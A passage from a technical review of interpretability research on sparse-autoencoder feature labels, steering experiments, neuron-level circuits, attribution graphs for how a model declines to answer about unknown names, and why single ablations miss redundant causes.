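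A 2026 experiment with personality settings shows how a feature can track a quantity without controlling it. A developer fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B on prompts that contained numbers for five personality traits, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. Several SAE features had correlations of about 0.9 with the number, but steering them had little or no reliable effect on the model's personality. A direction built from contrasting anxious and calm prompts did change it, and none of the number-tracking features were among the 32 most aligned with that direction. These features probably represented the number itself rather than the trait. However, in one test the neuroticism of the model's replies was unrelated to the setting (a correlation of −0.015), so there may have been little link between the setting and the model's personality for these features to control. For refusal, detection and steering partly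 overlapped, with 13 of the top 32 detecting features also among the top 32 for steering.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*. For the same five traits, they found SAE features that steer the model in both directions. They chose features partly by checking the text the model generated, which may explain the difference.

### AxBench and the choice of features

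*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of reading and writing, with 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels of SAE features. The detection half tested how well each method recognised texts containing a concept, and the steering half tested how well it brought the concept into replies to ordinary instructions. As in Louapre's test, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for every concept and used the one that did best on a separate set of instructions, so a single badly chosen strength cannot explain a poor result.

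The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and to steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
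| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a direction trained only to detect) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, and fine-tuning came next, with scores of 0.615 to 0.741. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. More importantly for labels, replacing the labelled feature with the best detector raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe, which does not use an SAE, had the same problem. It was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature.

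Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels favour individual words over more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the SAEs' poor performance. AxBench therefore tests SAEs together with their labels. A feature with the wrong label gets a low score even if it steers perfectly towards something else.

Arad and colleagues argue that the features were badly chosen, and repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B after discarding those with low output scores.

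| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as run by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as run by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the original run. But their own run already scored higher than the original before they discarded any features, and discarding features multiplied the scores by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Together, the two changes closed about four-fifths of the gap to ReFT-r1 at layer 20, and at layer 31 the SAE scored higher than ReFT-r1. They closed 40% of the gap to prompting at layer 20 and 35% at layer 31. Discarding features presumably also drops the concepts they stood for. If so, the higher averages cover only the concepts for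 which the SAE has a good feature, not all 500.

In a separate test, raising the minimum output score for features to 0.9 increased the number of concept-related tokens per reply from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because it counts the same 20 tokens that define the output score. AxBench is better evidence because it uses an independent judge.

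*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest activation statistics were not the best set for steering. This may be partly because SAEs often split a concept across several features, and a ranking by activation can miss some of them.

Even features that affect the output may need a large dose. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept features that were active more often on task prompts than on neutral ones, then discarded any that barely changed the next-token probabilities when pushed. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 still did not respond within the range of doses. Many later-layer features could therefore look mislabelled if tested at a single fixed dose.

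### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results using public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the basic results held up. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" activated on coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly on texts closer to the subject. Steering with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and a coefficient of −2 removed the mention of coffee from a sentence about a breakfast product from Brazil. More abstract features, such as one for regret and sadness, also behaved as labelled.

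Other labels did not describe their features' effects. A layer-29 feature labelled "references to coffee" activated on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's activations and effect were consistent with each other, but the label misdescribed both. Steering the feature only on prompts about drinks would probably have confirmed the label.

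Activation also depended on context. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did on "cup of poison". Another, labelled as about climate change, was active on 97% of tokens. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 had the same label, "references to coffee", but different activation patterns and effects.

A feature's effect could also change with the steering coefficient. A feature for the effects of coffee on health made coffee the model's favourite drink at a coefficient of 5. At 6 and 8 the model named hot tea first, and at 8 its grammar began to deteriorate. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to the American robin at all three coefficients.

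These detours are weaker evidence than they seem. Ronge and colleagues show only one sampled continuation for each setting, and when the decision margin is small, almost any push could have changed baseball to soccer. They also chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the study does not establish how common failures are.

They report that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little influence. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers, but a difference in steering strength may explain it. Arad and colleagues scaled the strength to the largest SAE activation on the prompt, so it could grow along with the activations, and *Look Before You Steer* found that deeper layers need stronger steering to produce an effect.

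### From "I" to "we"

A single steering run may also confirm a label that fails at other doses. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) treat each run as one cell in a grid. Each column is a dose, and each row is a steering target, which can be one feature, several features together, or a random direction.

The researchers studied how three small chat models answer open questions such as "what fascinates you?". Each model defaults to a narrow vocabulary, and Gemma-2-2B usually explains that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. The researchers ranked SAE features by how much more active they were in replies with this vocabulary than in other text, then labelled the top features based on the replies that activated them most. They labelled one Gemma feature "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison".

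The table shows the results of steering it, based on 36 replies at each dose (12 to each of three prompts). A reply counts as using the "we" voice if its first three sentences contain at least two words like "we" or "our", and if these outnumber words like "I" or "my".

| Coefficient | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies in the "we" voice | Replies flagged as degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 2.8% | 100% | 13.9% |
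| −200 | 61.1% | 100% | 0% |
| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 97.2% | 5.6% | 0% |
| +100 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| +400 | 55.6% | 0% | 13.9% |

With a push of −200, about a quarter of the average length of the residual stream, the model gave replies such as "We could say we'd go with the concept of 'generative AI'". The text was about as varied as usual, and 89% of replies met a stricter test for repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen call this a mode switch and conclude that the label describes only one of the direction's two coherent effects.

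The label correctly predicts that a negative push reduces disclaimers, but it is incomplete because it omits the "we" voice. "Switch" is also a bit strong, because at −200 every reply uses "we" but 61% still contain a disclaimer. Nearly all the change in pronouns happens between 0 and −100, and without intermediate doses it is unclear how abrupt the change is. Perhaps the push only makes openings like "As a large language model, I" less likely, leaving "we" as the most probable alternative. Random pushes could help test this, but on Gemma the researchers checked those for broken text, not for pronouns.

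A Qwen3-1.7B feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" contradicts its label more directly. If the label were accurate, turning the feature up would produce more disclaimers. Instead, their frequency fell from 87.5% to 34.4% at a coefficient of +500 and to zero at +1000, and the model began to "ponder on the nature of thought". Turning the feature down also reduced disclaimers, to 72.9% at −500 and 3.1% at −1000.

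This particular label is part of the problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave Claude Opus 4.7 the four replies that activated the feature most, without telling it where they came from. In two separate runs, it described them as introspective reflection or self-reflection, which is fairly close to what the steered model wrote. These descriptions did not include the steered model's use of the contemplative style for recipes and car engines as well.

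### Telling a new voice from broken text

Most of the contemplative Qwen replies steered at +500 also drifted into repeating the same phrases. Only 12 of the 96 passed the stricter repetition test, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard detector flagged none of the repetitive replies.

That detector flags very short replies, the same word at least six times in a row, and long runs of a single character. It would miss a reply that repeats "I ponder on the nature of thought" three times, because no word directly follows itself. The ratio of different words to total words in that reply is 7 to 21, or 0.33, compared with 1 for the sentence written once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore divide the average ratio at each dose by the average for unsteered replies to the same prompts.

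| Model and push | Vocabulary relative to unsteered text | Flagged by the standard detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, disclaimer feature, −200 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Llama, top-ranked feature, +10, practical prompts | 1.09 | 0% |
| Qwen, disclaimer feature, +500 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Qwen, three features together, +500 each, practical prompts | 0.35 | 0% |
| Qwen, three features together, −1000 each | 0.95 | 30.6% |

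The fourth row is the most worrying, because the detector did not flag text whose vocabulary had shrunk to about a third of normal. The last row shows that the vocabulary measure also misses some problems, so researchers need both. The Llama result shows that steering can bring a feature's vocabulary into unrelated text without this damage. The steered model used its typical language about AI and science in 50% to 80% of replies about recipes, engines and tyres, and 83% of the replies passed the stricter test. The researchers have not yet checked their thresholds against human judgements.

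Another common check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, using the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher for less predictable text. For mode switches, this check favors broken text over fluent text, because repetition is easier to predict than a fluent reply in an unexpected voice. The contemplative replies scored 6.8 times as high as normal text. Another feature, which produced strings with a comma after every word, like "I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", scored only 1.3 times as high.

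This undermined a search for more mode switches. Before generating any text for the search, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set three criteria that a mode switch had to meet: the feature's typical vocabulary became at least 30 percentage points less common than at its peak, the detector flagged fewer than 10% of replies, and the text was less than twice as surprising as normal. They applied these criteria to the 50 top-ranked Qwen features, using 12,000 replies at five doses. Only the comma feature met them, and the contemplative switch was missed.

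They then searched the same replies for any large change in the nouns used. AI judges rejected all ten top candidates as degenerate, apparently including the contemplative one, although their instructions were to reject by default. The search therefore found no further coherent switch, but it can't show that such switches are rare. At the doses that change Qwen's style, its text is usually already repeating itself. The researchers did not run the search on Gemma or Llama, whose text stayed varied, and they don't estimate how often labels are incomplete.

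### Pushing three features at once

A feature may seem to have no effect on a task because researchers have only pushed it alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder about the cosmos. Pushing any one of them to −500 left practical answers intact. When they pushed all three to −500 together, a recipe for tomato soup kept its headings and layout but listed "Tomato Vc. 100+" as an ingredient. Other replies gave steps for changing a tyre that were full of invented codes.

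Because the three directions overlap slightly, the combined push has a length of about 955. This is longer than a single push, so the comparison needs controls of about the same length.

| Push on Qwen | Length | Replies with placeholder text |
|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 each | 955 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
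| Five other sets of three features, −500 each | about 950 | 0 of 360 |

On the soup recipe alone, placeholders were flagged in 4 of 12 replies when the three features were pushed and in 2 of 400 when random directions were pushed. Most of the random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The size of the push therefore doesn't explain the placeholders. Pushing just any three features doesn't explain them either, although other sets led to as many as 54% of replies being flagged as degenerate. On Gemma, pushing three features up by 200 each broke 58% of practical replies, compared with 1.7% for pushes of the same length in random directions.

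It is less clear that combining the features matters. The confidence intervals for the three Qwen features together and for the philosophy feature alone overlap slightly. In Llama, pushing one feature down as far as the combined push did nearly as much damage as pushing three. The length of the push also affects the result when the Qwen features are turned up. Turning up all three by 500 each brought philosophical vocabulary into 32 of 36 practical replies. The philosophy feature alone brought it into none of 45 replies at +500, but into 25 of 45 at +1000, which matches the length of the combined push.

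Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model needs at least some of these features to fill a text with meaningful content, and that the others compensate when one is suppressed. But this kind of suppression subtracts a fixed amount whether or not the feature is active. They chose features that were more active in introspective replies than in practical ones, so the features were probably only weakly active in a soup recipe. The subtraction would then have pushed their activations far below zero, perhaps further than any ordinary text does. Setting the three activations to zero would test more directly whether the recipe depends on these features.

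## Methods for mapping features and circuits

Researchers must find a feature before they can steer it or test its label. They usually look in an SAE's dictionary, which may have no entry for whatever controls a behaviour or may split it across several entries. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but their largest dictionary for the model had features for only about 60% of them. Anyone who wanted to steer towards one of the others would have had to use a related feature, and a poor result would have been due to the dictionary rather than the model.

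### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary fills some gaps but also divides concepts more finely, which is called feature splitting. San Francisco had one feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Ablating one of the eleven leaves the other ten in place, so a lack of effect doesn't show that the model has no use for the concept.

Absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes it in features that track the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on "short", which had a separate feature in the dictionary.

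The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by perpendicular unit vectors s and t, so the activation is s on "snake" and s + t on "short". The obvious dictionary contains s and t, and both features are active on "short". But the SAE can also use only one feature there, by giving its "short" feature the direction s + t and having the encoder for "starts with S" read s − t, which keeps that feature inactive on "short".

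| | Dictionary with s and t | Dictionary with s and s + t |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" feature on "snake" | 1 | 1 |
| "Starts with S" feature on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error on either word | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the two words perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours it.

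The first feature's top-activating texts would not reveal the gap, because they all contain words starting with S. If a researcher set the feature to zero while the model was spelling "short", nothing would change, because the feature was already zero. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model does not use first letters. Steering with the "short" feature has a different problem, because it also pushes the model towards "starts with S". A refusal feature could fail to activate on one kind of request for the same reason, and would still appear to work on all the others.

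### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs activations exactly. Researchers who steer with one therefore often add the reconstruction error back to the activations, so that the model works normally apart from the intended change. This means that anything the SAE failed to capture also continues to affect the model's output, without the researchers observing it.

The part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct can matter a lot. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) could predict about half of the error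 from the original activation with a linear formula, which suggests that the error isn't just noise.

The stronger claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size has less support. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions changed its predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as adding random errors of the same size. But when Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison using random errors with a more realistic covariance, the SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect.

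### Dictionaries that disagree

Two SAEs trained on the same model may learn quite different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features each on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs had only about 30% of their features in common.

The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that some features of a larger dictionary carried information that a smaller one lacked, while others only replaced features the smaller one already had. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So there is no obvious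 size at which a dictionary contains the model's real units. The usual summary scores don't help much, because they often fail to distinguish an SAE trained on a real model from one trained on a network with random weights.

If steering along a direction reliably switches a model into French, that result holds whether or not another dictionary contains the same direction. But if the other dictionary lacks it, the result is weaker evidence that the model itself uses that direction as a unit.

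### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may not fit on a single direction. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* gives the example of some networks in which the seven weekdays lie in a plane and a rotation turns each day into the next. A dictionary can list a separate direction for each day, but the list leaves out how the days are arranged.

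The arrangement of features affects steering. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day 51.4 degrees further round, Thursday is at 154 degrees. When Thursday is pushed along the Monday direction, the nearest day is Wednesday at a dose of 0.7, Tuesday at 1.4 and Monday at 2. A researcher who treated Monday as an independent feature would find that its label failed to predict the result at the first two doses. The tennis feature that first changed a model's favourite sport to soccer behaved somewhat like this, though nobody has shown that models arrange sports this way.

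### What newer designs fix

TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of features active, and JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their size. Both reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs at a given level of sparsity. Both still encourage absorption, because they favour using one active feature over two. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK dictionaries varied more between training runs than those of ReLU SAEs.

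*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduces Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. The SAE learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, and each one has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose the smallest contains only the "starts with S" feature from the example above. If the feature is inactive on "short", the squared error is 2, compared with 1 if it is active. Inactivity therefore adds 1 to the loss, which is more than the 0.59λ that absorption removes unless λ is above about 1.7. In language models, Matryoshka SAEs reduced both problems but reconstructed activations slightly less accurately.

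*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al., 2025) makes dictionaries for vision models more consistent by building each direction from averages of real activations. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page for *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire discusses a method that recovers subspaces instead of single directions. For example, it represents a rabbit in a few dimensions, with the ears in one part of the subspace and the face in another. Balsam doubts that any single tool will prove best, and he considers feed-forward blocks fairly sparse and tractable already.

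### Neurons as an alternative

If he is right about feed-forward blocks, researchers could study the neurons directly. Neurons are part of the model, so they have no reconstruction error and do not depend on SAE training. The usual objection is that they are polysemantic, which *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still describes as a widespread and fundamental problem.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a circuit takes more neurons than SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The parents", after which the verb should be "are" and not "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verbs, kept the top ones as they were, and set all the others to their average activations. They scored the result as

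faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D is the logit difference with only the circuit working normally, with no neurons working normally, and with the full model. If the full model favours "are" by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the fully ablated model by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the preference then disappeared.

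About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, so the neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had often used a feed-forward block's outputs, which mix the neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100. Most of the remaining gap with SAEs came from how the neurons were ranked. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the gates, the normalisation and the attention weights as constants and needs only one backward pass. RelP is a rough approximation, but they tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

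Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, and the attention heads kept working throughout, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The comparison also depends only on the number of neurons, so they may still be hard to interpret.

### One main job per pole

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence of superposition and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. The essay attracted attention partly because he had helped to establish the view he rejects in it.

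He counts jobs per "pole", because a gated neuron can act in two opposite ways. Its activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a function called SiLU:

n = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

When the gate is 3 and the up reading is 2, the activation is 5.7, so the neuron adds 5.7 times its direction to the stream. When the up reading is −2, the activation is −5.7, so the neuron subtracts the same amount. These are the neuron's positive and negative poles, and different texts may activate them. When the gate is −3, the neuron is nearly off, and either up reading gives an activation of only about 0.3 in magnitude.

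From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In such an audit, the auditor works out what each neuron in a sample does and judges how many jobs it has. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons from the much older GPT-2 XL, and found that about 70% had one main meaning. His earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

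Sampling error on the 70% figure is only about 4 percentage points either way. The standard for what counts as one meaning is a much larger source of uncertainty. The newsletter thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, tools and criteria.

Cammarata counts a neuron's smaller, related responses as part of its main function. One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation and contrasts it with superposition, which would group unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes.

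IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds this standard too loose and says several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. I think his objection applies less to the V-shape example than to the "iy" one. Someone told that a neuron detects V shapes could correctly predict that it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann, whereas someone told only that a neuron detects "iy" would be unlikely to predict that it responds to "do it yourself".

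Nanda also worries about completeness. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. An unexplained remainder of 3% would still be roughly 100,000 poles in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles.

Even if individual neurons are readable, other features may be spread across several neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to an early image model and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. Evidence about polysemanticity therefore does not settle whether superposition is present.

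Two groups have published more technical work since the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper of 10 November, sorts a neuron's firings into "modes" according to the subcircuit the neuron belongs to each time. One neuron for Colorado turned out to have a rare mode for tornadoes. The paper also tests whether descriptions predict how neurons fire, and concludes that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Testing predictions answers Nanda better than counting meanings does, because a description that is too loose should predict badly. But Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, and the paper comes from the same company as the essay.

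In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports part of Cammarata's view, though a neuron that adds one concept can still fire on many unrelated inputs.

### Whether a readable neuron is an understood one

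One neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts: a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. A reader could therefore find the description sensible and still not know what the neuron does.

Cammarata partly agrees. In a passage quoted in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares neurons to control flow and suggests asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. Researchers have to intervene on the model to answer that question.

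Arora and colleagues studied how a model answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with large estimated effects on the answer, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Then they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the sixth group, labelled "state", did not change the top answer, although its neurons had equally readable descriptions.

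Arora and colleagues could make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions by changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group. They multiplied the activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. This shows that the neuron can control the choice in this setting, but not what it contributes elsewhere or whether other neurons could do the same.

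The second gap affects neurons that seem to predict false answers. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that small sets of neurons could detect hallucinations across models and datasets, but found that the selection was not unique. Neurons that detect hallucinations well are therefore not necessarily where hallucinations arise. Conversely, *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post on Gemma-2-2B, reports small sets of neurons with large causal effects but expresses less confidence that people can interpret them.

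Readable neurons are still useful for steering a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and could steer with them about as well as with trained methods. A causal explanation also requires knowing what turns the neuron on and what happens downstream.

### A switch that researchers have traced

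The best example so far of such an explanation concerns whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. Using SAEs, the earlier paper *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found some features in Gemma 2 that were active on names of films, cities, songs and athletes the model knew facts about, and others that were active on names it didn't know. Turning up an "unknown" feature made the chat model refuse questions it could normally answer, and turning up a "known" feature made it invent facts about people who did not exist. The SAEs were trained on the base model, so fine-tuning for chat had apparently reused a distinction the model had already learned.

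In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the chain of causes further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and said it could find no record of Batkin.

To see why, they used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. They substituted these features for the blocks to get a replacement model. For each prompt, they copied the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and added error terms to correct any remaining difference between the two models. With these fixed, every feature's input is a sum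 of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors.

An attribution graph displays those sums. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate outputs, and each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another. The researchers removed the less important nodes and grouped similar features by hand.

In the graph for Batkin, features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this activation. In the graph for Jordan, features that represent him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the default. The numbers in this table are made up, but their signs match the study.

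| Contribution to "can't answer" | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| User–assistant conversation | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar name | +2 | 0 |
| Known answer | 0 | −6 |
| Sum | 5 | −3 |
| Activation after a ReLU | 5 | 0 |

If a researcher gradually turned down the "known answer" features for Jordan, "can't answer" would stay off until those features fell below half their normal strength. This is an example of the inhibited default with a hidden threshold described earlier.

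Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing the features in the original model. For Batkin, they turned up "known answer" or turned down "unfamiliar name" or "can't answer". Each change fairly consistently made the model output that he plays chess. None of these features represents chess. The changes removed the refusal, and the model guessed instead.

The same circuit may also explain some ordinary hallucinations. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. In the graph, his name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model apparently could not recall any of his papers. A familiar name seems to have been enough to activate these features. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on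 one case, and other false answers may well have other causes.

### How much the graph explains

The interventions are good evidence for the main arrows because the researchers made the changes in Haiku itself, not just in the replacement. But they observed the reply only at chosen strengths, so the interventions establish what turns the refusal on and off but not how abruptly it changes. They also often had to push features well beyond their normal range, for example to a negative multiple of the original activation. They attribute this to the transcoder capturing only part of each mechanism.

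Without its error terms, the replacement model is a fairly rough copy of the original. The accompanying paper *Circuit Tracing* by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reports that, for a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Adding the error terms makes the replacement match the original exactly on a given prompt, but these terms are unexplained by definition. If a large contribution comes from an error node, it can't be traced any further.

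The method also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. It copies the attention weights from the original run, so the graph can show that a head moved information about Jordan to the end of the question but not why the head attended to his name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found that their features affected how strongly later heads attend to the name, so part of the known-entity circuit's mechanism may lie in the step the graph doesn't explain.

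Inactive features are also missing. The "can't answer" feature is off in the Jordan run, and the researchers could tell that this mattered only because they had the Batkin run for comparison. Researchers could easily overlook a suppressed default that nobody thought to look for.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a fraction of what the model does. They present their cases as examples of mechanisms that exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

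The neuron-based work of 2026 eases some of these limits. Arora and colleagues found six groups for the Dallas question that match those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, even though the model and units were different. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. But RelP holds the attention weights constant too, and the graphs are still very large. Starting from 1,000 neurons in the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. Their later system, *ADAG* (2026), automatically groups and describes the parts of a graph.

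A complete graph for one prompt might still cover only one of several routes to the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that facts reach the output through several readable paths, and that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong.

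## Removal experiments: backup, resistance and what one intervention proves

Researchers usually test whether a model needs a feature by removing it, but a single removal can underestimate a part's role. If a fact can reach the output by several paths, blocking one may change nothing, even if that path normally contributes. Some parts also respond to the removal itself.

### Two switches and one lamp

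Suppose that a lamp lights if either of two switches is on, and that both are on. Turning off one switch leaves the lamp lit, and it goes dark only when both are off. Each switch is sufficient to keep the lamp lit, but neither is necessary. The light is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the standard use of "overdetermination" is for causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

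Now replace the switches with two features, either of which keeps a model's replies in French.

| Features left active | Replies in French | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | – |
| B (A ablated) | 100% | 0 points |
| A (B ablated) | 100% | 0 points |
| Neither | 0% | 100 points |

A researcher who ablates one feature at a time assigns both an importance of zero. Averaging over more prompts only makes this wrong conclusion look more secure, because the loss from ablating either feature alone is zero on every prompt. Ablating both together causes a loss of 100 points, so the whole effect comes from their interaction.

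Everyday events rarely have two sufficient causes at once, but *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks. It points out that developers can prune networks or train smaller copies without losing much performance. It also describes cases in which ablation easily finds one cause but finds its backup only after the first cause has been removed.

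### How models make up for a missing part

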